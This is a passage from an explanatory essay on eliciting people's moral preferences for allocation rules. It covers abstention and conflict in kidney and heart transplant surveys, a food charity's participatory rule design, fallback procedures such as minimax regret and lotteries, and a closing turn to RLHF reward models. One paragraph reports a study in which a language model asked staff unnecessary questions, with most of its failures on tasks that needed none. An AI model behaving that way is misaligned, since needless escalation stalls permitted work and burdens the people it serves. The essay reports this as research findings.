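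People can postpone a decision without feeling conflicted, though. Medical Xpress (2016) reports on a model by the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia in which people postpone a choice simply because they haven't made it by a certain time. In his example, someone can't choose between a seven-day Alaskan cruise and a seven-day Caribbean cruise at the same price. When a six-day Caribbean cruise is added at that price, people usually choose the longer Caribbean cruise. If Bhatia is right, some people who abstain in a survey only need more time. Both accounts predict that people abstain more when the options are close, so the rate of abstention can't distinguish them. The consumer studies may also be a poor guide to choices about kidneys, since shoppers who wait may find something better, unlike survey respondents who abstain.

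Some apparent indecision may come from how people simplify a choice. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted models that first transform each attribute by a learned rule and then combine the results by a fixed rule, such as Bradley-Terry. The first step can represent habits like those in the kidney interviews, where some people cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. These models predicted pairwise kidney choices at least as accurately as earlier ones. They are a good remedy when a plain weighted sum misdescribes how people think, but they don't solve the problem of forced answers, because a model can predict which patient someone will pick without showing whether that person had made up their mind.

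### What a designer gains by recording indecision

Flanigan and Si ran a second set of simulations to see whether a program learns faster when people can say that they are undecided. One comparison was ideal forced choice, in which people always answered as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In the other, people could abstain, but the program discarded those answers. Each program asked 100 questions.

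Error here means the summed differences between the true and learned weights, which can be at most 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, the program that used undecided answers reduced its error to below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for ideal forced choice and 0.34 when the program dropped undecided answers. After 25 questions, its average regret was 0.03 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent and 1.8 per cent for the other two methods. Needing fewer questions matters because people can answer a few dozen in a survey, but hundreds would be a burden.

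In the charity example, an undecided answer can be more informative than a forced choice. Suppose a designer knows that the board member gives proportionality a weight of 0.40, but not how she divides the other 0.60. Ignoring noise, a forced choice of B over A shows that her weight on egalitarianism is between 0.30 and 0.60. If the designer also knows that the board member's conflict threshold is 0.25, a report of conflict places that weight between 0.21 and 0.39. (The true value is 0.35.) The second range is narrower because a report of conflict shows that the two sides are nearly balanced, while a forced choice shows only which is stronger.

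Dropping the undecided answers removes the information they carry and biases the sample, because the remaining answers come only from pairs the person found clear. With both thresholds at 0.6, the error after 100 questions was 0.62 if the program dropped undecided answers and 0.012 if it used them. Ideal forced choice did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

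The program learned almost as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds as when it was given them beforehand. Whether people reported conflict and indifference separately or just said that they were undecided also made almost no difference to learning the weights. But with a single "undecided" button, the charity could not tell whether the board member was indifferent between two rules or in conflict. If she is indifferent, the charity can adopt either rule without going against anything she cares much about, whereas if she is in conflict, either choice sacrifices something important to her.

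The size of the gain depends on some generous assumptions. In the simulations, reports of conflict are noisy, but simulated people report indifference whenever the total is below the threshold and never otherwise. Every answer therefore shows with certainty which side of the threshold the total is on. Real people are unlikely to be so exact. The program also chose the questions, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that undecided answers may help less if the questions are random.

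They also raise the objection that people may abstain to save themselves the effort of deciding. This would be a serious problem, because the more a program infers from an abstention, the bigger its mistake when the abstention is false. Suppose the board member clearly prefers A to C but, because she is tired, says she is undecided. The designer would take her at her word and conclude that the weight of proportionality is between 0.17 and 0.36, when it is 0.40.

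The votes in the first kidney study partly test the objection that people flipped a coin to avoid effort. If those people would otherwise have answered like everyone else, the coin-flip option should have taken the same proportion of each patient's votes, but it took about a quarter of the more popular patient's and about half of the other's. If they would otherwise have clicked at random, it should have taken the same number of votes from each patient, but it took about 195 from the more popular patient and 80 from the other. Neither explanation fits on its own, but a mixture does, with about 37 per cent of the coin flips replacing random clicks and the rest replacing ordinary answers. The totals can't rule out that many of the coin flips were made to save effort.

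People may also choose the coin because they think a lottery is the fairest way to treat the two patients, or because they don't want to be responsible for the result. McElfresh and colleagues mention both possibilities. Someone who wants a lottery has made a decision, so recording her as undecided would be a mistake too. (Wording made little difference to language models, which rarely chose any version of the undecided option in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025).)

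A researcher could look for effort-saving by including pairs in which one patient is better in every respect. Moral conflict gives no reason to abstain on those pairs, so abstentions there would suggest that the respondent wants to finish quickly. Response times would also help, since people torn between two patients should usually take longer to abstain than people skipping the question. Forcing a choice doesn't prevent effort-saving. A tired respondent can click on the left-hand patient just as quickly as on the coin, and the designer will record that click as a preference.

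## What should a participatory design process ask?

An "undecided" button improves a question about two patients or two pantries, but designers can also ask other kinds of questions. In Lee and colleagues' food charity project, the same people answered pairwise questions, wrote their own scoring rules, and then judged which of the two represented them better.

The charity, 412 Food Rescue, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to non-profit organisations. Staff chose the recipient of every donation by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day, and 20 per cent of the organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. The 23 participants were three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions over a year. The people who ate the food did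 not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and they knew little about how it worked.

### Learned models and handwritten rules

After answering 40 to 50 pairwise questions, participants who wanted to go further wrote an explicit rule. They assigned points for factors such as travel time and poverty rate, and the organisation with the most points would get the donation. They then tried the rule on three to five pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100 pairwise questions to retrain their learned models.

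To compare the two models, each participant answered 50 new pairwise questions. A researcher then showed them both models as graphs, labelled only X and Y, and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model, and five chose the rule they had written.

*WeBuildAI* reports complete results for fourteen people. On average, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of their new answers and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. The learned model did better for ten people and worse for three, all volunteers. For one of these volunteers it predicted 56 per cent, little better than chance, while her own rule predicted 80 per cent. The researchers noticed that learned models did badly when people said they were applying their rules inconsistently.

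This comparison favoured the learned models, because it tested them on the kind of question they had learned from. Many participants had also built their learned models last, after more thought. A model can predict someone's pairwise answers without representing their views, since they might reject some of those answers on reflection. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, although the learned model predicted 90 per cent of his answers and the rule only 76 per cent. He trusted the thinking behind the rule more than he trusted his answers, and believed policy should come from principles.

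The kind of question also changed what people paid attention to. When one of the charity's decision-makers compared pairs, she thought about daily operations and focused on travel time. But when she wrote a rule, she favoured organisations in areas with low incomes and high poverty. She chose the learned model in the end, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most to her in practice. A volunteer who had favoured small organisations in some answers and large ones in others decided, while writing a rule, that size should not matter.

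Both kinds of model scored one organisation at a time, so neither could include a target share for a district. But two of the factors, the weeks since an organisation's last donation and the number of donations it had received in three months, brought some of the rule's history into each question. In the earlier example with two parcels, an ordinary score gave both to the relative. A score that counted past parcels heavily against a recipient would give the relative the first parcel and the other person the second, which is one of the two best results.

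### How the models voted

For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients. The researchers combined the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives the last option in a ranking no points, the one above it one point, and so on. All but one participant thought some roles should count for more than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. With three staff and eight recipient organisations, each employee had about five times as many votes as each organisation.

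Lee and colleagues simulated the combined rule on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. The less favoured half of the organisations received about 20 per cent of the donations, compared with 5 per cent under the staff's own choices. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and 100 when one organisation gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, and the median journey fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

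Choosing at random would have lowered the Gini index further, to 32, so the gain in equality is not good evidence that the rule captured people's principles. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, since neither the staff's choices nor random ones favoured those areas. The charity had not yet used the rule for real deliveries when the paper appeared.

### Comparing whole policies

A designer can ask people which overall results they want instead of asking about single cases. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues did this with 26 people from academic communities in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). Each question compared two imaginary policies by six results, including years of life gained per donated heart, survival on the waiting list, and transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups. In one example,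 the second policy gains 10.4 years per heart instead of 9.7 and prevents 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but it lowers the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 62.6 to 57.2 per cent.

Asking people to compare policies improves on the way the US transplant system has gathered public views for its new scoring rules, because a policy comparison specifies the differences being weighed. In the transplant exercise, people see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which matters more if all else is equal. The question has no clear answer unless they know which blood types are being compared and how large the difference in distance is.

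A program fitted a weighted sum of the six results to each person's answers. This took about 40 questions on average and 74 at most, and people who gave up stopped after about eight. The average weights were highest for years of life gained (0.37) and survival on the waiting list (0.28), and were about 0.1 for each of the two disadvantaged groups' transplant rates. The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted sum and simulated it on records from April to December 2019. The trained policy achieved 95 per cent of the best value possible with perfect knowledge of which patients and hearts would arrive, compared with 66 per cent for current US policy.

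These percentages measure how well each policy scores under the average weights, not how well the weights represent people. A simple policy that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years achieved 92 per cent without consulting anyone. But the weights did affect who received hearts. The transplant rate for disadvantaged communities was 66.2 per cent under the optimised policy and 60.8 per cent under the simple one.

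To check the weights, Zilberstein and colleagues gave each participant ten further questions, and the fitted model predicted 76 per cent of the answers. When they ignored errors on pairs that the model rated as nearly equal, the figure rose to 91 per cent. The questions were new, not repeated, so the errors could come from noise or from a poor fit. Language models that were also given participants' written explanations did no better than the weighted sum.

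Participants could also answer "too close to call", and they did so on 12 of the 260 further questions (5 per cent). The program treated this answer as meaning that the two policies had nearly the same value. That suits someone who is indifferent, but someone torn between 692 deaths and fairness to disadvantaged patients might not consider the choice close, and there was no option for reporting conflict. We therefore can't infer from the 5 per cent rate how many people felt torn. The rate also isn't comparable with the 30 per cent rate of coin flips in the kidney study, which used different questions and wording.

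### What a weighted sum of results can express

Transplant rates describe a whole policy, so a participant doesn't need to guess what happens in other cases. But a weighted sum of rates still can't express proportionality. Suppose two equally needy groups should have equal transplant rates, and a participant compares three policies:

| Policy | Rate for the first group | Rate for the second group |
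|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 50% |
| Q | 60% | 60% |
| R | 50% | 70% |

She prefers Q to both P and R. But Q is exactly halfway between them, so any weighted sum of the two rates gives Q a value halfway between theirs and can never rank it above both. If the columns are two recipients instead of two groups, a weighted sum can't represent egalitarianism for the same reason.

A practical remedy is to add results that measure the principles directly, such as the distance from the target shares, the benefit to the worst-off recipient, and the share of matched cases that the policy decides the same way. A weighted sum of these measures can express all three principles, as it did for the food charity's board member. Dropping the weighted sum is less practical. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's values can be any increasing function of the results, finding the best policy can require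 an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of results.

None of the six results in the heart study measures equal treatment. A policy could give two groups the same transplant rate and still treat the patients in many matched pairs differently. The researchers chose the six results using earlier work and input from clinical experts, and participants could not add a principle that was missing.

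### Asking for principles in words

Flanigan and Si propose that a designer first ask each person to describe how the rule should and should not behave, and turn each principle into a formula. The person would then answer pairwise questions and explain the answers. If an explanation revealed another principle, the designer would add it to the list and reinterpret all the earlier answers.

One answer can mean something quite different once the designer knows the principles. The person who gave *a* a parcel because of a 60 per cent target, for example, seemed to be biased against her relative, *b*. If she has named both principles, the designer can work out that proportionality favours *a* by 0.20 on average and family favours *b* by 0.50. With a weight of $w$ on proportionality and the rest on family, her choice of *a* means, ignoring noise, that

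$$0.20\,w > 0.50\,(1 - w), \quad \text{so} \quad w > 0.71.$$

Her true weight is 0.8, so a single answer has ruled out most of the wrong weights. This assumes that she gives every background equal weight. The theorem about local questions relied on the same assumption.

The method fails for egalitarianism in the two-parcel example, where the average gap is zero and the weight drops out of the inequality. Flanigan and Si accept this limit and say that such principles need richer questions. Asking people to compare whole policies could work, because a designer who has heard the principle in words can add its measure to the list of results.

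Nobody has yet tested the proposal with participants, but the kidney interviews suggest that verbal answers may be more useful for identifying principles than for weighing them. Interviewees ruled out attributes such as race without being prompted, which comes close to stating a principle of equal treatment, but they could not give weights.

Flanigan and Si see the translation from words to formulas as the weak point, but argue that a rough list of someone's real principles is better than an exact score that leaves them out. A designer can also check a translation by asking participants, for example, whether deciding 90 per cent of matched cases alike is any better than deciding 70 per cent alike. Someone who says no may hold the all-or-nothing version of equal treatment.

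Flanigan and Si describe *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, by Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), as the closest earlier work on principles that ordinary scores can't express. The paper is about dividing goods fairly, and it lets people care about several objectives at once, such as reducing inequality. But it takes each person's weights on these objectives as given and examines how well off people are under the resulting allocation, so a designer would still have to find the weights.

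In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio and colleagues, 2025), participants choose between options and give their reasons, and a program estimates how important each value is to them. If the reasons and choices conflict, the program prioritizes the reasons, on the assumption that people who choose by weighing values will mention those values when explaining their choices. Explicitly addressing these conflicts improved the estimates.

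The kidney participant who ruled out working hours but then used them in a choice shows the appeal of this approach, because only the explanation revealed that the concern was quality of life. But people can also invent a reason after choosing, and a program that gives reasons priority over choices will then draw the wrong conclusion with high confidence. Liscio and colleagues also work with an easier task. According to Flanigan and Si, participants in that work judge a small set of policies directly, so principles about the whole rule cause no difficulty, and the program adds up the values, so conflicts between them cannot persist.

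People may also object to the options themselves. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that participation through individual preferences may hinder distributive justice. A parent who ranks the available schools cannot use the ranking to say that the schools should be better or that the city should allocate places differently. Starting with an open question at least lets people raise these objections.

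### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

A program can save time by choosing each question based on the answers so far. In the earlier example, the designer knew only the board member's weight on proportionality, so the weight on egalitarianism could be anywhere from 0 to 0.60. Comparing rules A and B split that range at 0.30. If the board member prefers B, the next question can split the upper half at 0.45, and five questions in total narrow the range to about 0.02. In simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, random questions had not pinned down six weights after 250 attempts, while their method for choosing them needed about as many questions as the real participants later did.

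The saving has a drawback, because good adaptive questions use pairs that the program predicts will be nearly balanced. People waver most on these pairs and are likely to feel conflict. If the board member departs from her usual answer on 14 per cent of questions, she has only a 47 per cent chance of giving her usual answer to all five.

Noise on close calls does fairly little harm, but a mistake or change of mind on a clear pair does a lot. If her true weight is 0.35 and she slips on the first question, the program searches below 0.30 and ends up close to 0.30, an error of only about 0.05. If her true weight is 0.55, the same slip produces an error of about 0.25. A program can limit this harm by never ruling out a weight completely on the basis of one answer. Zilberstein and colleagues found that the method with the best theoretical guarantee on the number of questions was also the most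 sensitive to noise, and chose another with 30 per cent less error in noisy conditions.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied these risks for moral questions in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Adaptive methods assume that preferences stay the same during the survey, that the model can represent them, and that answers are not too noisy. In simulations that broke these assumptions, adaptive questions sometimes did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse. Adaptive questions remained useful when preferences changed only a little and the model was roughly right.

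A wrong model is the hardest of these problems to notice. Some people in the kidney interviews, for example, cared only whether a patient had any dependants. A program that assumes a fixed value per dependant will choose questions to estimate that value, and may include too few comparisons between patients with one and three dependants to show that the difference doesn't matter to these people. Random questions are less efficient, but they give a designer data for trying another model. A sensible process begins with a random batch and keeps some random questions for testing at the end.

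### Showing people their contradictions

The final comparison in the food project let participants see where their rule conflicted with their answers. A designer could also ask people to resolve each conflict.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants which axioms, or basic conditions of consistent choice such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke an axiom they had selected. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit.

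An experiment in Helsinki had the opposite result. Most participants who resolved a conflict between a principle and a choice gave up the principle and kept the choice. So a designer can't assume that people regard the principle as their real view and the choice as the mistake.

One possible explanation is that people break axioms of choice and moral principles for different reasons. Someone who breaks an axiom often gains nothing by it, and sees this once it is pointed out. A moral principle stated in a few words usually leaves out exceptions, and a hard case may reveal one. A person who says that whoever has waited longest should always come first, and then chooses a dying patient who joined the list last week, may have found such an exception. They could add it to the principle instead of giving the principle up, so an experiment that only lets people give up a principle will make them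 look less principled than they are.

Lee and colleagues hoped to help participants reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. On this view, a participant's revised answer has more authority than her original one because she first answered knowing about only one case, and revised that answer after seeing how it fit with the rest of her views.

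Some people will change an answer simply because a researcher has implied that it is wrong. People also change answers to hard questions without any prompting, so some revisions would have happened anyway. The designer also influences the result by choosing which contradictions to show. If participants only see cases in which equal treatment has drawbacks, they will abandon equal treatment rather than the principles it conflicts with.

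Some apparent contradictions don't need resolving either. The egalitarian whose cyclic choices gave three people one parcel each made no mistake. If a researcher persuades her to "correct" the cycle, one of the three people gets no parcel.

A revised answer deserves more weight if it lasts and the person can explain what changed. To test whether it lasts, a researcher could ask the original question again a week or two later without mentioning the contradiction. A comparison group should answer the same questions on the same days without seeing their contradictions. If revised answers are no more stable than the comparison group's, the revision was probably noise. A researcher could also vary whether people state their principles before or after judging the cases, because a person who always defends whichever came first has not shown which view should have more authority.

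### A short protocol

The four approaches detect different things and make different demands on participants.

| Approach | What it can detect | What it can miss | Demands on participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole policies | Principles about shares and the worst-off, if the results measure them | Principles that the list of results leaves out | About 40 questions with six results each |
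| Principles in words | Principles the designer did not think of | How much weight each has | An interview and a check of each formula |
| Adaptive questions | Precise weights, if the model is right | A wrong model or a change of mind | Few questions, but mostly hard ones |
| Showing contradictions | Conflicts between stated principles and choices | Whether a revision will last | A further session, which took 60 to 90 minutes in the food project |

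A designer could combine them in the following order. The sequence as a whole is a proposal and would need a pilot.

1. Ask people in an open interview how the rule should behave and what it should never do. Let a random half do this after the case questions instead, to see whether the order matters.

2. Ask about 40 random questions about single cases, and state what each recipient has received recently. Every question should let people say that either option is fine, that they feel torn, or that they need more information. Include a few pairs in which one option is better in every respect, because people who abstain on those are probably saving effort.

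3. Repeat six of the pairs on two later days, with the sides swapped. Four should be pairs that seem close for that person, and two should be easy. This adds only 12 questions. If three answers form a cycle that would affect the rule, repeat those three pairs about 20 times each, over several sessions.

4. Ask a few of the cases again with a different history. For example, the pantry that had gone without last month might now have had three deliveries. If a participant's answer changes more than her repeated answers did, she holds a principle that depends on the rest of the rule. When only the two recipients' own histories matter to her, the designer can keep asking about cases and add those histories to the model. When she wants to know about the shares of whole groups, or about recipients who are not in the question, it is time to move to policies.

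5. Describe whole policies by the principles people named, using measures such as deliveries to the worst-off recipient or matched cases decided alike, and state the amounts. Adaptive questions are useful here, as long as people can still say they are torn and the designer keeps about ten random questions to test the fit.

6. Show people their main contradictions last. Let them change the answer, give up the principle, add an exception to it, or leave both as they are. Keep the original answers, and ask the same questions again a week or two later.

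## What should the rule do where people could not decide?

Some participants will still be torn after every step of the protocol, but the rule has to give an output. If the food charity has bread and no verdict on who should get it, waiting is also a decision, because the bread spoils. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that people may have to choose before they have finished judging.

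An incomplete ranking still rules out some options. *Reason and Justice* distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. The two are the same when a ranking is complete. The board member has two weightings of proportionality, egalitarianism and equal treatment: (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.40, 0.20, 0.40). With these she can't rank A against B, so she has no optimal rule. A and B are both maximal, and C is not, because A and B each beat C under both weightings.

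In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi also holds that a rational choice need not be optimal, only "admissible", meaning that it is best under at least one permissible way of evaluating the options. A and B are both admissible, since B is best under the first weighting and A under the second.

Levi's test is stricter than Sen's. Suppose a compromise rule, D, splits the food 55 to 45, gives the worst-off recipient two deliveries a month and decides 82 per cent of matched cases alike. It scores 0.59 under the first weighting and 0.60 under the second. D beats A under the first and B under the second, so no rule beats it under both. It is therefore maximal and passes Sen's test, but it fails Levi's because it is never the best of the four.

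A good argument for excluding D is that it would never come first if the board member averaged the two weightings according to her confidence in each. D would get only 0.595 even at the level of confidence where A and B tie at 0.60, and A or B would be further ahead at any other level. Only someone who especially wants to avoid a bad result under either weighting has a reason to choose D.

### When the missing answer makes no difference

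Research on voting with incomplete preferences similarly distinguishes a possible winner, which wins under at least one way of filling in the missing preferences, from a necessary winner, which wins under all of them. If each weighting counts as one way of filling in the board member's missing preferences, A and B are possible winners and there is no necessary winner.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a test of when to ask another question. Let $\Gamma(w)$ be the set of acceptable outputs under possibility $w$. A system should act without asking if

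$$\bigcap_{w \in W} \Gamma(w) \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if at least one output is acceptable under every remaining possibility. If each possibility has acceptable outputs but they share none, the system should ask. If no output meets the requirements at all, more information about preferences won't help, and the system should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

In one of their examples, four residents rank four apartments, and the household wants the apartment whose lowest rank from any resident is highest. The first resident has not said whether she prefers the third apartment to the first. The first apartment wins either way, because its lowest rank is third, from another resident, and every other apartment is somebody's last choice. In a second version, she has instead not said whether she prefers the first apartment to the second. Whichever she ranks last loses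 and the other wins, so the household has to ask her.

The charity can use the same test on each delivery. Rules A and B may send most loads to the same pantry, and nobody needs to decide between the rules for those loads. This also works for principles about the whole rule, because the shared output is part of both rules.

If the charity used a language model to decide when to consult staff, the model might consult them too often. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 4,320 tasks, half of which needed no question or change. It got 93 per cent of the decisions right, but 303 of its 321 failures were on the tasks that needed no question or change. On a subset of the tasks, its accuracy rose to 98 per cent when the instructions described the form of the answer more clearly and asked for supporting evidence. When a designer has listed the weightings, though, an ordinary program can check exactly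 whether those weightings agree.

### Minimax regret

For the loads on which A and B differ, the charity needs some other criterion. Minimax regret chooses the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. If $x_k$ is the score of rule X on principle $k$, the largest regret of X is

$$\max_{w \in W} \left( \max_Y \sum_k w_k y_k - \sum_k w_k x_k \right).$$

For each weighting, this takes the gap between X and the best rule, and then keeps the larger gap.

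| Rule | Regret under the first weighting | Regret under the second weighting | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| B | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Minimax regret selects A from the original three rules, although B is best under the first weighting alone. If D is available, minimax regret selects D, which Levi's test excludes. Li and colleagues note that minimax regret can select a compromise that falls short under some possibility, whereas their own test requires an output that is acceptable under all of them. The two tests give more similar results if "acceptable" means good enough. If the board accepts any rule within 0.10 of the best, A is acceptable under both weightings, but B is acceptable only under the first.

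The result depends on how the designer scales the scores. If the designer scores equal treatment from 0 to 100 per cent, instead of setting the worst rule's 70 per cent to 0, and keeps the same weights, B beats A under both weightings, by 0.83 to 0.63 and 0.78 to 0.76. If the designer drops C and D and rescales, A beats B under both weightings, by 0.80 to 0.20 under the second. Either choice of scale would remove the board member's indecision without anyone consulting her.

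A careful designer would convert the weights along with the scores, so that each weighting still ranked the rules as before. But the converted weights must again add up to one, and rescaling them can shrink the regrets under one weighting more than under the other. This can't reverse the result in the choice among A, B and C, because B's largest regret is twice A's and a change of units can alter that ratio by a factor of at most 1.6. It could reverse the result if the two regrets were closer.

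### Passing the case to a person

The rule could also leave undecided cases to a member of staff. This makes most sense when participants were undecided because they lacked information that staff can get, for example by phoning a pantry to ask whether its freezer is full. When two principles conflict and everyone knows the facts, the staff member may be just as torn as the participants were.

Referral can also bring back the uneven shares that 412 Food Rescue had when its staff chose every recipient by hand. If the rule referred 30 per cent of the donations on one of the charity's busiest days, staff would still face about 30 hard choices. Under that pressure, they might decide by travel time. Referral also puts equal treatment at risk, since two employees, or one employee at different times, may decide matched cases differently. Staff can follow proportionality and egalitarianism only if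 they see how much each district and pantry has already received.

### Drawing lots

Drawing lots takes almost no effort and favours nobody. It works well when people are indifferent between the options. When principles conflict, it gives each side a chance, but the losing side still had strong reasons behind it.

A lottery gives similar cases equal chances but often different outcomes. If a fair coin decides each of two matched cases separately, they get the same outcome only half the time, so the measure of equal treatment used for the charity falls to 50 per cent on such pairs. Someone who thinks equal treatment means equal chances would see nothing wrong with this. The designer has to find out whether participants think equal treatment means equal chances or equal outcomes.

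Separate draws also make the shares uneven in the short run. If a coin assigns ten loads to two districts with equal targets, each gets exactly five only about a quarter of the time, and the split is eight to two or worse about 11 per cent of the time. In the earlier example with two people and two parcels, one person gets both parcels half the time if a coin decides each parcel, but each person always gets one if a single toss decides between the two even allocations. A designer who wants to draw lots should therefore draw between complete plans where possible.

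The charity could also draw lots between rules A and B. Giving A a two-thirds chance would reduce the largest expected regret to 0.06. But the charity would then use whichever rule won, perhaps for years, so the people it served would be subject to that rule, not an average of the two.

### A fixed tie-break

A procedural tie-break, such as choosing the nearest pantry, is predictable and easy to audit. It treats similar cases alike as long as it doesn't depend on protected characteristics or anything that reveals them. Alphabetical order would fail this test if the pantries' names showed their religion.

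A fixed tie-break favours the same recipients every time, which hardly matters if ties are rare. Researchers who study scoring rules often assume an arbitrary order for tied options, and because their scores vary continuously, exact ties almost never occur. Undecided cases may be much more common. In the kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues, 30 per cent of answers were coin flips. If a charity automatically chose the nearest pantry in 30 per cent of its decisions, distant pantries could receive far less, whatever the participants thought about distance.

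A tie-break based on past deliveries avoids much of this. The load could go to whichever pantry has waited longest since its last delivery, which helps the pantries that have received least. Two cases would then count as matched only if the pantries' recent delivery histories were also the same.

### Taking turns

The charity could also alternate between the two sides of the conflict, for example by using rule A one month and rule B the next. The long-run split would be 55 to 45, and its squared distance from the target shares would be a quarter of rule B's. The worst-off recipient would average at least 2.5 deliveries a month. If matched cases always fell in the same month, 80 per cent of them would be decided alike. The totals would be 0.63 and 0.61, and the largest regret would be 0.06, which is lower than for either rule alone.

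Alternation is weakest on equal treatment, because one pantry might lose a load in March and a matched pantry win one in April only because the rule had changed. If the share of matched cases decided alike fell below about 78 per cent, alternation would have larger regret than A.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, ask whether one fixed scoring rule, rather than taking turns by the calendar, can share out decisions among people who weight the features of an option differently. They call a rule individually proportional if, for example, people who make up 40 per cent of the population agree with its ranking on at least 40 per cent of pairs in the long run.

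The usual method of averaging everyone's weights can fail completely. If 60 per cent of people hold one set of weights and 40 per cent hold exactly the opposite, the average points in the majority's direction and the minority loses every pair. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each set of weights as a direction and minimises the squared angles to all of them, counting each group by its size. Here, it lies 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 from the minority's. If options vary evenly in all directions, agreement is

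$$1 - \frac{\text{angle}}{180^\circ},$$

so the majority agrees with the rule on 60 per cent of pairs and the minority on 40. Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean gives every group at least its share under this condition, however many groups there are.

The theorem concerns different people, but a designer could treat one person's two weightings as two groups of equal size. Suppose the board member's weightings applied to three features of each pantry. The directions of the two weightings are only about 21 degrees apart, so they agree on about 89 per cent of pairs. Even a rule that always used the first weighting would agree with the second on far more than the guaranteed half of pairs. The guarantee is too weak here, and the designer should look at the 11 per cent of pairs on which the weightings disagree.

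Where the two weightings disagree, the direction halfway between them lets each prevail half the time. If both sets of weights are scaled to the same length, it also settles each disagreement in favour of the weighting with the larger margin. Using the weightings in alternate months can't do that, because the outcome would depend on the date rather than on how much is at stake. The compromise is a fixed rule, so it decides like cases alike if its features leave out protected characteristics. But like any rule that scores one pantry at a time, it can't ensure target shares or protect the worst-off unless its features include each pantry's history.

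The guarantee is similarly weak in data from real respondents. In the Moral Machine, kidney and food charity data, the average angle between two sets of weights ranged from 21 to 62 degrees, and the ordinary average lay within about one degree of the angular mean. Baharav and colleagues then kept only the two features that made respondents disagree most. In the kidney data, the ordinary average then gave the worst-served person 0.3 times the agreement she was entitled to, while the angular mean gave her 3.3 times. But each of the 404 respondents was entitled to agreement on only 1/404 of the pairs, so even 3.3 times that is less than 1 per cent of them.

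Sharing decisions in the long run doesn't guarantee every group its share in a single round. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed scoring rule can give that guarantee for each batch of options, although the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. An existing voting method, Proportional Sequential Borda, comes much closer. It repeatedly picks the option with the most points and then reduces the weight of the voters who supported it. A charity that assigned a week's loads together could use this method, but explaining to a pantry why it lost would be harder.

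| Response | Proportionality | Egalitarianism | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Depends on seeing each group's share so far | Depends on seeing who has gone without | At risk, since people differ and change their minds |
| A separate lot for each case | Roughly met over many cases | A recipient can lose repeatedly | Equal chances, often unlike outcomes |
| Fixed tie-break without history | Shares can drift steadily | The same recipient can always lose | Met if the tie-break ignores protected characteristics |
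| Alternating rules A and B | Better than B alone | Better than A alone | Matched cases in different months may differ |
| Fixed compromise weights | Not ensured | Not ensured | Met if the features leave out protected characteristics |

### What to disclose

Whichever response the charity adopts, the participants did not judge that this pantry should get the load. Flanigan and Si object to forced comparisons partly because such comparisons treat a choice made in conflict as if the person fully endorsed it. The charity would make the same mistake if it said that its rule "reflects the community's values" in cases that the designers' procedure decided.

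The charity could record one of three grounds for each decision: the participants' clear judgement, a result that all the admissible weightings produce, or the fallback procedure. It could also publish how often each ground applied. If it uses minimax regret, it should publish the weightings and the scale as well, since changing the scale alone can change the choice between A and B. The charity could tell a pantry that did not receive a load that participants' principles supported both pantries, and that a procedure chosen by the board decided between them.

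It also helps to say whether participants were indifferent or conflicted. Flanigan and Si suggest that indifference shows where there is room for flexibility, and conflict shows where a decision is morally difficult. If participants were indifferent, the charity can reasonably choose the shorter drive. If they were conflicted, the pantry that lost has a serious complaint even if the procedure worked perfectly. If Chang is right that a hard comparison stays open even after people make a decision, the board should expect to revisit the choice.

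Disclosure may invite appeals and lobbying over the fallback. But the fallback is the board's own choice, and people can challenge it without disputing anything the participants said. The board can also strengthen its position by asking participants what the rule should do when they are torn. If most choose a lottery, the charity can say that they endorsed the method, but not that they preferred the pantry that won.

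## What follows for AI systems trained on human preferences?

Developers of language models use the same choice model as the kidney and food studies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, and train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard reward model is a version of Bradley-Terry, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

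### From comparisons to a reward

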